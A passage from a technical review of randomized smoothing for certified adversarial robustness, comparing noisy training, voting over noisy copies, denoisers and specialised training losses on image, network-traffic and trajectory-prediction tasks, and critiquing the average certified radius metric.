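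This smaller advantage appeared only on CIC-IDS-2018. On HIKARI-2021, noise on every feature gave 99% for LLaMA3-8B, compared with 82% for restricted noise. On RT-IoT2022, noise on every feature gave 67% and 60% with two noisy copies, where restricted noise failed, but restricted noise was ahead by 18 and 17 points with four copies. The certificates also cover different attacks, since noise on every feature protects against changes to any feature.

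Li tested only 40 connections per class (fewer in one small class), or 120 to 168 per dataset, and fine-tuned with a single random seed. The 95% interval for the 76% result runs from 69% to 82%. The gains of 43 to 55 points from noisy fine-tuning on the first two datasets are far too large to be sampling error. The 4-point advantage of restricted noise could easily be sampling error, and Li advises caution about differences below four or five points.

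#### The same attack with and without a vote

Li also ran the same attack against a noise-trained language model with and without a vote over 20 noisy copies of each input, which avoids the main problem with the comparison by Gao and colleagues. The attack found harmful changes using a separate XGBoost model and then applied them to the language model. The vote reduced the attack's success rate by between 2.4 and 10.5 percentage points. The attack still succeeded on 8.6% of correctly classified connections in CIC-IDS-2018 and on at most 1.6% in HIKARI-2021. The vote therefore added some protection beyond noisy training, but how much it would add against an attacker with access to the language model is unknown.

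### Weak noise needs no retraining

A network trained without noise can still be accurate when it classifies by a vote over noisy copies of the input, if the noise is weak enough. Cao and Gong designed their region-based classifier to meet this condition. According to *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018), the classifier draws 10,000 points per vote from a cube small enough to keep the vote as accurate as the original network on ordinary test images. Gao and colleagues accept that smoothing works without noisy training in this case, but only because the noise is small.

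Sharad and colleagues propose a cheaper defence, Randomized Squeezing, which also leaves the network's training alone. It has three steps:

1. Add a random amount between −δ and δ to each colour value, and clip the result to the valid range.
2. Simplify the image, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours.
3. Run the existing network once on the result.

A single run shows how much noise an ordinary network can tolerate with some help from the simplification step, but it is not randomized smoothing because there is no vote. On CIFAR-10, δ = 0.05 reduced clean accuracy only slightly, while larger values reduced it sharply. At δ = 0.05, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.029 and a typical length of 1.6, about a ninth of the typical length of 13.9 at σ = 0.25.

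Both defences worked reasonably well against attackers who did not know about them. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, measured on 100 adversarial images per attack.

| Attack, unaware of the defence | Region-based vote | Randomized Squeezing with median filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 34.7% | 53.44% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | 79% | 70% |

Attackers who knew the full defence defeated both, although more randomness forced them to take more steps or make larger changes. Sharad and colleagues conclude that these defences cannot deter such attackers, which are the kind that smoothing certificates normally assume.

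Weak noise would not give a useful certificate. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.029, the certified radius would be only 0.11 even if the network gave 100,000 noisy copies of an input the same label. Carlini and Wagner needed an average perturbation of 0.56 to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so the certificate would mostly cover perturbations that the network already withstood. Certifying a useful radius takes stronger noise, which makes an ordinary image network fail.

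### Predicting where a car will go

Smoothing alone has done better outside classification. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested models that predict a vehicle's path from its recent movements, as a self-driving car must. The attacker is another driver who makes small, physically possible changes to their own movements so that the prediction is as wrong as possible.

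The output is a path instead of a class, so smoothing averages 20 predictions from noisy inputs rather than counting votes. Schumann and colleagues added noise either to the vehicle's recorded positions or to its control inputs, such as acceleration. They tested two predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT. Most experiments smoothed models trained without noise, so they test smoothing alone. On rounD, a dataset of traffic at German roundabouts, they also trained both predictors on noisy inputs.

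The table gives the average error on rounD in metres, with the noise set to 0.25 metres. The last two columns show the error when the attacker could alter the path by up to 0.25 metres or 1 metre.

| Predictor | Noise in training | Smoothing | No attack | Attack, 0.25 m | Attack, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | No | None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++ | No | Positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
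| Trajectron++ | No | Controls | 0.53 | 2.82 | 4.88 |
| Trajectron++ | Yes | Positions | 0.30 | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| Trajectron++ | Yes | Controls | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT | No | None | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| ADAPT | No | Positions | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| ADAPT | No | Controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| ADAPT | Yes | Positions | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| ADAPT | Yes | Controls | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

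Smoothing positions reduced Trajectron++'s error under the smaller attack by more than two thirds, without any retraining. It also nearly tripled the error in ordinary traffic, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that smoothing does not compromise normal accuracy. Adding noisy training helped Trajectron++ whether the noise was on positions or controls, and with noise on controls it reduced the error from 2.82 to 0.49 metres. For ADAPT, noisy training helped with noise on positions but worsened the results with noise on controls, which was the better option.

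Averaging may explain why smoothing can work at all without noisy training. A noisy prediction that is half a metre off is still useful in an average, whereas a noisy image that gets the wrong label only adds a wrong vote. Stronger noise could still make predictions much worse. With 1 metre of control noise and no noisy training, Trajectron++'s error under the smaller attack was 10.6 metres, about twice its error with no defence.

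These results measure average error under one attack and include no certificates. Schumann and colleagues do not make clear whether the attack targeted the smoothed predictor or the original one. If it targeted the original, the results probably overstate the benefits of smoothing. The experiment also leaves out a noise-trained predictor without smoothing, so it covers three of the four possible systems.

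### The four systems with their results

The figures in the table below come from different studies, and only those from the same study are comparable. A dash means none of these studies measured the combination. The random-noise figures are for ResNet-50 on the Gaussian-noise part of ImageNet-C, and the trajectory errors are for Trajectron++ under the 0.25-metre attack.

| System | Accuracy under random noise | Under attack | Certified accuracy from smoothing |
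|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29% (Rusak and colleagues) | Average distance to an adversarial example 0.56 on CIFAR-10 (Carlini and Wagner); trajectory error 4.99 m (Schumann and colleagues) | None |
| Training noise only | 58% (Rusak and colleagues) | Average distance 0.66 on CIFAR-10 (Carlini and Wagner); often close to the smoothed network, but under a different attack (Gao and colleagues) | None |
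| Smoothing only | – | Severe loss of accuracy at lower noise levels than with noisy training (Gao and colleagues); trajectory error 1.41 m or 2.82 m (Schumann and colleagues) | 14–57% at radius 0.05 on two traffic datasets, with language models (Li) |
| Both | – | Accuracy rises with noise, then declines (Gao and colleagues); trajectory error 1.17 m or 0.49 m (Schumann and colleagues) | 68–100% on the same traffic datasets (Li); 42% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 (Cohen and colleagues) |

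## Whether training noise helps smoothing, and how much to use

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes training the base classifier on inputs with added Gaussian noise as the most common training strategy for randomized smoothing. Noisy training restored the accuracy of the majority vote in most of the image and network-traffic experiments, but those results are for particular networks and datasets. Pal and Sulam looked for a general rule and found that training noise can make a smoothed classifier more or less accurate on clean inputs, depending on how the classes are laid out in input space.

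### Averaging probabilities and averaging decisions

Pal and Sulam consider two classes, 0 and 1. Let h(x) be the probability that an input at x belongs to class 1. The best possible classifier returns 1 wherever h(x) is at least one half. They assume that training always finds the best classifier for the data it receives, so any change in accuracy comes from the noise and not from a failure to learn.

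In noisy training, the examples at a point x are ones that the noise has moved there from nearby. According to Pal and Sulam, the best classifier therefore averages h over the neighbourhood and then decides:

$$f_\alpha(x)=\mathbf 1\big[\;\mathbb E_\eta\,h(x+\eta)\ge \tfrac12\;\big]$$

(The bold 1 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not.) Smoothing a classifier trained without noise reverses the order. It decides at each noisy copy and then averages the decisions:

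$$g_\beta(x)=\mathbf 1\Big[\;\mathbb E_\varepsilon\,\mathbf 1\big[h(x+\varepsilon)\ge\tfrac12\big]\ge \tfrac12\;\Big]$$

Suppose the noise moves x to one of three points with equal probability, and h, the probability of class 1, is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 at those points. The average is 0.57, so noisy training gives class 1, but smoothing takes a majority vote and gives class 0 because h is below 0.5 at two of the three points.

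The order makes no difference if h is always 0 or 1, because the decision at each point then equals the probability. Noisy training alone and voting alone then produce the same classifier at the same noise level. A system that uses both takes a vote at noise level β over the decisions of f_α.

The formula for f_α is not correct in general. The derivation in Pal and Sulam's appendix treats the noise as independent of the noisy input. The noise is independent of the clean input, but a noisy example in an empty part of the space must have come from some distance away, so its position reveals something about the noise. If p is the density of the data, the probability of class 1 at a noisy position x is

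$$\frac{\mathbb E_\eta\big[h(x+\eta)\,p(x+\eta)\big]}{\mathbb E_\eta\big[p(x+\eta)\big]}$$

for noise that is symmetric about zero. The densities cancel if p is constant over the reach of the noise. Pal and Sulam's formula therefore holds for evenly spread data, which photographs certainly are not.

### When regions of a class are far apart

The results depend on a quantity that Pal and Sulam call the interference distance. Take all the inputs for which the best classifier returns 1, and split them into connected pieces. The interference distance is the spacing between the pieces. (The theorem about harm uses the smallest distance between any two pieces, and the theorem about benefit uses the largest.)

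The theorem about harm from training noise covers a family of problems in which the class 1 pieces are balls, further apart than either training noise or smoothing noise can reach. For all of these problems, and at every smoothing level within that reach, any amount of training noise increases the smoothed classifier's error on clean inputs.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let h be 0.8 between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, and let the training noise be uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. Near the edge at 1, the average of h is 0.8 times the share of the noise that lands inside the interval. The average reaches one half only if that share is at least 62.5%, so the edge moves in from 1 to 0.875. Inputs between 0.875 and 1 now get class 0, which is wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%. In more dimensions, the vote also shrinks the ball, because less than half of the noise around a point on its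 curved surface lands inside. This shrinkage adds to the shrinkage from training.

This result depends on the density of the data. If the data are ten times as dense inside the piece as outside it, the correct formula moves the edge out to about 1.36. If the space between the balls is almost empty and α is slightly larger than β, noisy training pushes each boundary out so far that every noisy copy of a class 1 input is classified as 1. The vote then does not shrink the balls, although it would without training noise. The theorem holds for evenly spread data, but its conclusion can reverse for isolated clusters.

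Pal and Sulam also prove an upper bound on the extra error for regions of any shape. They take the largest ball that fits inside each region, reduce its radius by the shrinkage that both kinds of noise cause, and count only the data inside the smaller ball. The bound rises with α, which they take to mean that nobody can expect training noise to help without further assumptions about the data. That is fair as a claim about guarantees, but a rising upper bound does not show that the error itself rises.

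### When they are close together

In the example where training noise helps, the data again lie on a line, spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. Points from −0.02 to 0.02 belong to class 0, and the rest belong to class 1. The interference distance is the width of the class 0 interval, 0.04. The classifier returns 0 outside the range of the data. Both kinds of noise are uniform, and α and β here are their total widths.

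1. Without training noise, smooth with β = 0.93. The class 1 pieces have a combined length of 0.46, so class 1 gets at most 0.46/0.93 = 49.5% of the vote. The smoothed classifier returns 0 everywhere and is wrong on 92% of the data.
2. Now train with α = 0.1. At the centre of the gap, the noise covers 0.04 of class 0 and 0.06 of class 1, so the average of h is 0.6 and the classifier returns 1. The gap has disappeared.
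3. Smooth this classifier with β = 0.93. Class 1 now occupies a length of 0.5 and gets 53.8% of the vote at the centre. It wins or ties everywhere in the range, and a tie counts as class 1. The classifier is wrong only in the gap, on 8% of the data.

If the gap is wider than half of α, the training noise no longer fills it, and the benefit disappears. The swing from 92% to 8% also requires β to lie between 0.92 and 1. The "good" classifier never returns class 0 and does well because class 0 is rare.

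Pal and Sulam conclude that α need not equal β, and their formula implies that the two levels should be very different in this example. Under that formula, training with α = 0.93 gives the same 49.5% at the centre as smoothing did, so the trained classifier returns 0 everywhere and the error stays at 92%. But with the correct formula, matched noise works as well as α = 0.1. No training examples come from outside the range, so class 1 is in the majority at every noisy position and the error is 8%. The example still proves that training noise can help, but it is not a good argument against equal noise levels.

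Both theorems concern error on clean inputs, which Pal and Sulam call benign risk, leaving robust error for future work. A classifier that always returns the same class shows how much the two measures can differ, since no attack can change its answer. The theory also assumes that the classifier trained without noise gives the best answer everywhere, including on noisy copies. It therefore leaves out the main reason real networks need noisy training, which is that clean training data contains no noisy copies.

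### Tests on digits and photographs

Pal and Sulam first checked the theory on artificial data, with discs of radius 10 scattered over a square of side 100. When the discs were at least 3 apart, no amount of training noise helped at any smoothing level they tried. With smaller gaps, training noise helped once β was large enough. These calculations use the same formula for noisy training as the theorems, so they don't test whether that formula describes real training.

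In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Pal and Sulam trained a separate network at each of many closely spaced values of α between 0 and 1, and smoothed the networks at values of β in the same range. Each prediction used 100 noisy copies for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10. They counted errors on clean test images, 10,000 for MNIST and 4,000 for CIFAR-10.

At every smoothing level in their plots, the best α was above zero. It often differed from β.

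Pal and Sulam suggest that natural images have small interference distances, as in the narrow-gap example. The experiments are consistent with this, but they would have had the same results if noisy training helped simply by making the training images resemble the noisy images used in smoothing. Nobody measured the interference distance of either dataset, and Pal and Sulam say it is unclear how to do so efficiently.

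### Should the two noise levels be equal?

The usual advice, which goes back to Cohen and colleagues, is to set α equal to β. They held the smoothing noise at 0.50 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was lower when the levels differed, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. A likely reason for this asymmetry is that lighter noise is easier for a network that can recognise objects through heavy noise. Distance from the training data does not explain it, because noisy copies at clearly different levels lie in separate shells around the photograph whichever level is higher.

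*Robust and Accurate* (2022) later reported similar results after varying both the training and smoothing noise for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The network was trained with SmoothAdv, which uses attacks against the smoothed classifier as well as noise. The average certified radius was highest when the smoothing noise was equal or close to the training noise, except for networks whose training noise was too small to allow certification if used for the vote. For example, with 100,000 noisy copies, a vote at a noise level of 0.12 cannot certify a radius above about 0.46. Lowering only the smoothing noise often failed to improve clean accuracy, even though less noisy images might seem easier to classify.

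These results are compatible with Pal and Sulam's because the experiments measure different things. The α that gives the fewest errors on clean images may not give the largest majorities, and certified radii depend on the size of the majority. A fine grid can also find a slightly better α close to β that a few widely spaced levels would miss.

Someone who already has a trained network can choose only the smoothing noise, β. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) holds the training noise at 0.5, varies β, and finds a trade-off between certified accuracy and radius. The trade-off can be steep. By the formula for the radius, a top-class probability of 0.90 certifies a radius of 0.64 at β = 0.5, but the same radius needs a probability of about 0.995 at β = 0.25.

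Someone who can still train the network would do better to start from the radius they need, which sets a minimum for β because the largest certifiable radius is proportional to β. Setting α equal to β is a sensible first try, and slightly different values can then be compared by their certified accuracy at that radius on held-out images. The kind of noise has to match too, as seen in Li's intrusion detectors, where the noise used for voting was added to features that had received none in training.

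The average certified radius is a less reliable measure for this purpose. A wrong answer counts as a radius of zero, so large radii on easy images can make up for lost accuracy on hard ones. Mohapatra and colleagues published figures for CIFAR-10 networks trained and smoothed at the same noise level. The average radius was 0.51 at σ = 0.50 and 0.50 at σ = 1.00, but accuracy on the worst class fell from 42.4% to 20.8%.

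Training noise may be less necessary when the output is not a class. *Center Smoothing* certifies how far a structured output, such as a reconstructed image, can move when the input changes. Training without noise increased the error caused by smoothing and worsened the certificates, but they were still non-trivial.

### Labels that noisy training cannot keep

Even at the best noise level, a smoothed classifier is usually less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss to noisy training. They analyse an idealised classifier in which every training example x_i votes for its label y_i, with a weight that depends on its distance from x. For Gaussian noise this gives

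$$f_\sigma(x)=\arg\max_y\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

This is the best classifier for a finite training set with unlimited noisy copies of every example. Unlike Pal and Sulam's formula, it depends on where the data lie.

They prove that every training set has a critical noise level, below which the idealised classifier reproduces any labelling of the examples and above which it fails to reproduce at least one. The proof gives one example a different label from all the others. The classifier reproduces that label only if the example's weight at its own position exceeds the combined weight of the others there.

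The effect appears with just three examples, at −1, 0 and 1 on a line. At 0, the middle example has weight 1 and its neighbours have a combined weight of 2exp(−1/(2σ²)). Once σ exceeds 0.85, the neighbours outweigh the middle example, which then cannot have a label that neither of them shares.

The theorem probably explains little of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. Unrelated images in that dataset are about 16 units apart. If all 50,000 training images were that far apart, the others would outweigh a single image only above σ = 3.4. Even a thousand neighbours at half that distance would outweigh it only above about σ = 2.2. Researchers normally use noise of 1.00 or less. Some images have several near-duplicates, so their critical level is lower, but near-duplicates usually share a label, so being unable to label them differently does not reduce accuracy.

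The random-label test on MNIST removes that protection, because neighbouring digits then often have different labels. The networks that memorised fewer labels under noise also finished with a higher training loss. Gao and colleagues stopped training after 200 epochs, or passes through the data. Noise slows learning, so the networks might have memorised more labels with longer training, and the theorem may not fully explain the result.

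Limiting the labellings a network can fit has an advantage, because a network that cannot memorise arbitrary labels is less able to overfit. Its training accuracy is therefore a better guide to its test accuracy. On all four datasets with real labels, the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed as the noise increased, although both accuracies fell.

### Decision regions that shrink

Mohapatra and colleagues trace the loss mainly to the vote over noisy copies. They study the decision region of a class, which is the set of inputs the classifier assigns to that class. If the region is a ball of radius R, its centre is the safest point. But in d dimensions a noisy copy of the centre lands about σ√d away, and once that distance exceeds R, most copies fall outside the ball. The centre then loses the vote, as does every other point, so the region vanishes. With two classes and R = 1, this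 happens at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in 50.

Images have far more dimensions, but the space of valid images is also larger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every valid image lies within √d/2 of a uniform mid-grey one, where d is the number of dimensions. Mohapatra and colleagues show that if a class's decision region fits inside a ball of radius √d/2, no input in that class can be certified at σ = 0.708 or above, whatever the number of dimensions. Cohen and colleagues did certify CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.00, so some of their network's decision regions must extend well outside the space of valid images.

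Regions that extend forever in some direction do not vanish, but they can still shrink. The tip of a cone-shaped region retreats by a distance proportional to σ. On CIFAR-10, the result covers regions that fit in a cone whose sides are up to 83.2° from its axis, which is close to the 90° at which the cone would be a half-space and the vote would leave it unchanged.

A bounded region shrinks, as the term is used here, when the smallest ball around it gets smaller. A region can shrink and still gain inputs, for example when the vote fills a hole in its interior, so the theorems do not directly imply a loss of accuracy. The experiments do show a loss, and it differs greatly between classes. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after a vote, with and without noise in training.

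| σ | No training noise: worst class | Median | Best class | Training noise at σ: worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0% | 15% | 100% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | – | – | – | 20.8% | 72.8% |

Before smoothing, the network trained without noise had an accuracy of at least 78% on every class. After smoothing at σ = 0.50, its accuracy was zero on at least eight of the ten classes and 98% on one. The network assigned most of the space where noisy copies land to that one class. The same happened on ImageNet, where the median class accuracy fell from 78% without smoothing to 10% at σ = 0.25.

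### What noisy training repairs, and what it breaks

Noisy training restores much of this accuracy (right-hand side of the table). Mohapatra and colleagues use the same regions to explain the improvement. A compact class has many examples near its boundary, and noise moves copies of them across it. The network learns to label those copies as the compact class, so that class's region grows before the vote shrinks it.

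The growth and the shrinkage do not cancel exactly. At σ = 0.12, the noise-trained network classified 67% of cats and 92% of cars correctly. At σ = 1.00, it classified only 22% of cats and 68% of ships correctly. A user who looked only at overall accuracy or certified radii would miss how unevenly accuracy falls across classes.

Training with strong noise can itself cause errors. Mohapatra and colleagues prove this for data on a line in which a small part of one class lies far from the rest. For example, suppose half the examples are at 0 and belong to class A, while class B has 40% of all the examples at −1 and the remaining 10% at 9.

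- Without training noise, let the classifier give each point the class of the nearest example, which puts the boundaries at −0.5 and 4.5. In a vote with σ = 2, class B gets 60% at −1 and class A gets 59% at 0. Every example gets the right answer.
- With training noise at σ = 2, the best classifier moves the boundaries to about −1.4 and 5.1. At −1, the 50% of examples from class A now outweigh the 40% from class B, because the noise is much wider than the distance between them. Class A gets 58% of the vote there.

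Noisy training therefore reduces accuracy on class B from 100% to 20%, while class A stays at 100%. The vote reduces accuracy only after the training noise has moved the boundary.

One possible remedy is to estimate the average over the noise more accurately by using more noisy copies of each image. Standard training uses one at a time. Mohapatra and colleagues tried 10, 25 and 50, and the table gives the accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class for each.

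| σ | 1 copy | 10 copies | 25 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67% | 76% | 78% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 68% | 65% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 46% | 51% | 52% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 22% | 28% | 27% | 3% |

Ten copies helped at every noise level, though the gain at σ = 0.50 may be chance because it is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of standard training. Fifty copies made the worst class much less accurate at the two highest noise levels, and that drop is far too large to be explained by the same variation. Evidently, a better estimate of the noisy loss does not guarantee a better vote. Mohapatra and colleagues recommend limiting σ and adapting the training noise to the geometry of the data, but they give no method for doing so.

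## Making a model noise-tolerant without plain noise training

Randomized smoothing works well only if the base classifier is stable on noisy copies of the input, but that stability doesn't have to come from training on noise. Smoothing also needs this stability when the noise isn't Gaussian. Laplace and uniform noise, for example, give certificates for perturbations measured by ℓ1 size, the sum of the absolute changes to the input. In Lin and colleagues' comparison of three such methods on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 10–13% without noisy training, about what guessing would give, and 56–70% with it.

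The ways to get a stable base classifier differ in what the defender must have:

| Option | Access to the classifier | Data | What the defender trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Architecture and training code | The labelled training set | The whole classifier |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Labelled images | Some or all of the weights |
| Frozen classifier, custom denoiser | Gradients, or only its answers | Unlabelled images | A denoiser |
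| Frozen classifier, existing diffusion model | Only its answers | None | Nothing |

Fine-tuning comes after the frozen options here because its best results build on them.

### Attacking the vote during training

Adversarial training looks for a perturbation that fools f. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, found that this does not prepare f well for smoothing. Certified accuracy was noticeably better when the search tried to fool the smoothed classifier. Their SmoothAdv attack looks for

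$$\hat x=\arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\Big(-\log \mathbb E_\delta\big[F_y(x'+\delta)\big]\Big)$$

where F_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class. During training, the search estimates the average from one to eight noisy copies. The network then trains with the ordinary loss on noisy copies of x̂.

SmoothAdv averages the probabilities across the noisy copies before taking the logarithm, so its search favours perturbations that make the correct class less likely across the copies as a whole. Cohen and colleagues had suggested an attack that takes the logarithm on each copy and then averages, but found it ineffective. A few confident mistakes can dominate that average without changing the vote, as they can dominate the average noisy loss in training.

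Compared with Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, certified accuracy rose from 22% to 38%. These are the best results from many trained models, so a single run with untuned settings would probably gain less.

### Losses that need no attack

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the certified radius itself into the loss. Since gradient descent can't work with vote counts, they replace each class's share of the vote with ẑ_c, the average probability the network gives class c over k noisy copies, and minimise

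$$-\log \hat z_y+\frac{\lambda\sigma}{2}\max\{\gamma-\hat\xi,\,0\}\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{correct}],\qquad \hat\xi=\Phi^{-1}(\hat z_y)-\Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{c\ne y}\hat z_c\big)$$

The quantity σξ̂/2 is the usual radius formula with average probabilities in place of vote shares, and λ sets the weight of the radius term. Without the cap γ, the gradients could explode, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ rises from 2.5 at a probability of 0.5 to about 300 at 0.999. The radius term applies only to images that the averaged network already classifies correctly.

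Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, penalise disagreement between noisy copies instead:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\ell\big(F(x+\delta_i),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(F(x+\delta_i),\,\bar F(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here F̄(x) is the network's average prediction over the m copies, and ℓ is cross-entropy. The added term is small when the predictions on the copies agree and their average is confident. Two copies per image are usually enough. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, adding the term raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.2% to 57.6%, and clean accuracy fell by less than a point. But the term doesn't contain the true label, so it can also be small when the predictions agree on a wrong class. With λ = 40 on MNIST, the smoothed classifier often had the largest possible radius on any input, while its accuracy fell to chance.

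All these losses treat every image alike, or at least every correctly classified one. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2023), in *Confidence-Aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, vary the loss with the difficulty of the image. They make four noisy copies of each image and count how many the network classifies correctly. They draw a number K from a binomial distribution with four trials and that success rate, and train only on the K copies with the lowest loss (always at least one). If the network gets three of the four right, K averages about 3, so training often skips the hardest copy. When K is 4, the loss also includes the worst noise that a search can find near the noise in the four copies. K is always 4 for an image with four correct copies, but only 32% of the time for one with three.

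### Gains and training costs

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* compares all four methods to Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-110 at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The table shows the best result across the three noise levels at each radius.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
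| Gaussian noise | 81.3% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 57.0% | 33.7% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| MACER | 78.7% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| Consistency | 75.8% | 57.5% | 35.9% | 22.9% | 16.6% |
| Confidence-aware | 76.3% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |

The gains are modest at radius 0.5 and large at 2.0, where certified accuracy roughly triples. All four methods lose clean accuracy.

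The Gaussian row is stronger than the baseline in most earlier papers because it uses four noisy copies of each image at a time. With the usual single copy, the σ = 0.25 model had 76.6% clean accuracy and 42.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. About half of the 15-point gain that Jeong and Shin reported at that radius therefore disappears when the Gaussian baseline uses four copies.

The better losses take longer to train. Zhai and colleagues timed three methods on the same machine, with one P100 graphics card for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet:

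| Training at σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.3 hours | 54 hours |
| MACER | 62 hours | 118 hours |
| SmoothAdv | 83 hours | 193 hours |

On CIFAR-10, each MACER pass through the data took 16 times as long as a pass of Gaussian training, as expected from its 16 copies per image, and MACER made almost three times as many passes. Jeong and Shin measured much smaller differences at σ = 0.50 on a single TITAN X card: 4.6 hours for Gaussian noise, 8.7 for consistency, 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for SmoothAdv. SmoothAdv's training time depends heavily on the number of copies and attack steps, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The methods ranked in the same order by training time in both studies.

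### What the average certified radius rewards

Most of these training papers rank methods by average certified radius, the mean of the certified radii over the test set, counting each wrong answer as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* argues that researchers should stop using it.

The problem is that Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1, so a small increase in p_A on an easy image can add as much radius as a large increase on a hard one. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7 to its radius. Raising p_A from zero to 0.76 on a hard image, which corrects a wrong answer, adds about the same amount. Raising it only to 0.49 adds nothing, because the radius stays at zero until p_A exceeds 0.5.

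A classifier that ignores its input can therefore score well. Take a test set with two equally common classes, and compare a classifier that always returns class 1 with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The second is obviously more useful, because its vote is right on every image. But their order by average radius depends on the number of noisy copies used for certification:

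| Noisy copies | Always class 1 | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher average, because its average keeps growing with the number of copies while the useful classifier's can never exceed 1.28.

Real training methods show the same bias in a milder form. CIFAR-10 networks trained with them had more images with p_A close to 1, and more with p_A close to 0, than networks trained with Gaussian augmentation. The bias also appears in the size of the gradients, a rough measure of how much an image influences training. Easy images (p_A above one half) had gradients 0.45 times as large as those of hard images under Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.5, but 4.28 times as large under confidence-aware training.

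The paper tested how far this bias alone could go by modifying Gaussian augmentation in three ways. The new method discards hard images partway through training, samples images with large radii more often, and searches for harmful noise of the same length as the original draw. It had the highest average radius of any method at all three noise levels, with 0.844 at σ = 1.0 compared with 0.815 for confidence-aware training. It also matched or beat every other method in the CIFAR-10 table from radius 0.5 upwards, with 38.9% at radius 1.0 and 20.6% at radius 2.0.

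The paper acknowledges that the progress at large radii is real. But a recipe that deliberately neglects hard images can reproduce it, so a higher average radius is no evidence that a network handles those images better. Neglecting them doesn't always lower clean accuracy much. At σ = 0.5, discarding hard images without the recipe's other two changes left clean accuracy at 68.4%, compared with 68.7% for Gaussian augmentation, whereas the full recipe reduced it to 59.3%.

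The paper also surveyed 13 conference papers on smoothing from 2020 to 2024. Ten used a customised model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim only on average radius, without an improvement at every radius. The paper recommends reporting either the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius, as in the CIFAR-10 table above, or the whole distribution of p_A.

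### A denoiser in front of a frozen classifier

Someone who rents an image-recognition service can't retrain it, and its provider may not want to maintain a second, robust version. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, leave the classifier f as it is and train another network D to remove Gaussian noise. The system adds noise to the input, runs D, passes the result to f and counts the answers:

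$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big(f(D(x+\delta))=c\big)$$

The certificate still holds because the theorem allows any base classifier, and the denoiser D followed by the classifier f is itself a classifier. D only has to remove the random noise. Earlier defences used denoisers to remove the adversarial perturbation itself, and stronger attacks soon broke those defences.

The denoiser D can learn from either of two losses. The first is the squared difference between D(x + δ) and the clean image x. The second, called the stability loss, is the cross-entropy between f's prediction on the denoised image and the label f gives the clean one. It tolerates flaws such as a blurry background as long as f still gives the same label. Neither loss needs human labels, but the stability loss needs gradients through f. A defender who sees only f's outputs can train D on substitute classifiers, though D may not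 transfer to f. Each noise level needs its own denoiser.

| Base classifier | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no denoiser | 4% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Frozen, denoiser trained without access to f | 31% | 12% | 20% | 13% |
| Frozen, denoiser trained with gradients from f | 33% | 14% | 41% | 19% |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 52% | 39% | 45% | 21% |

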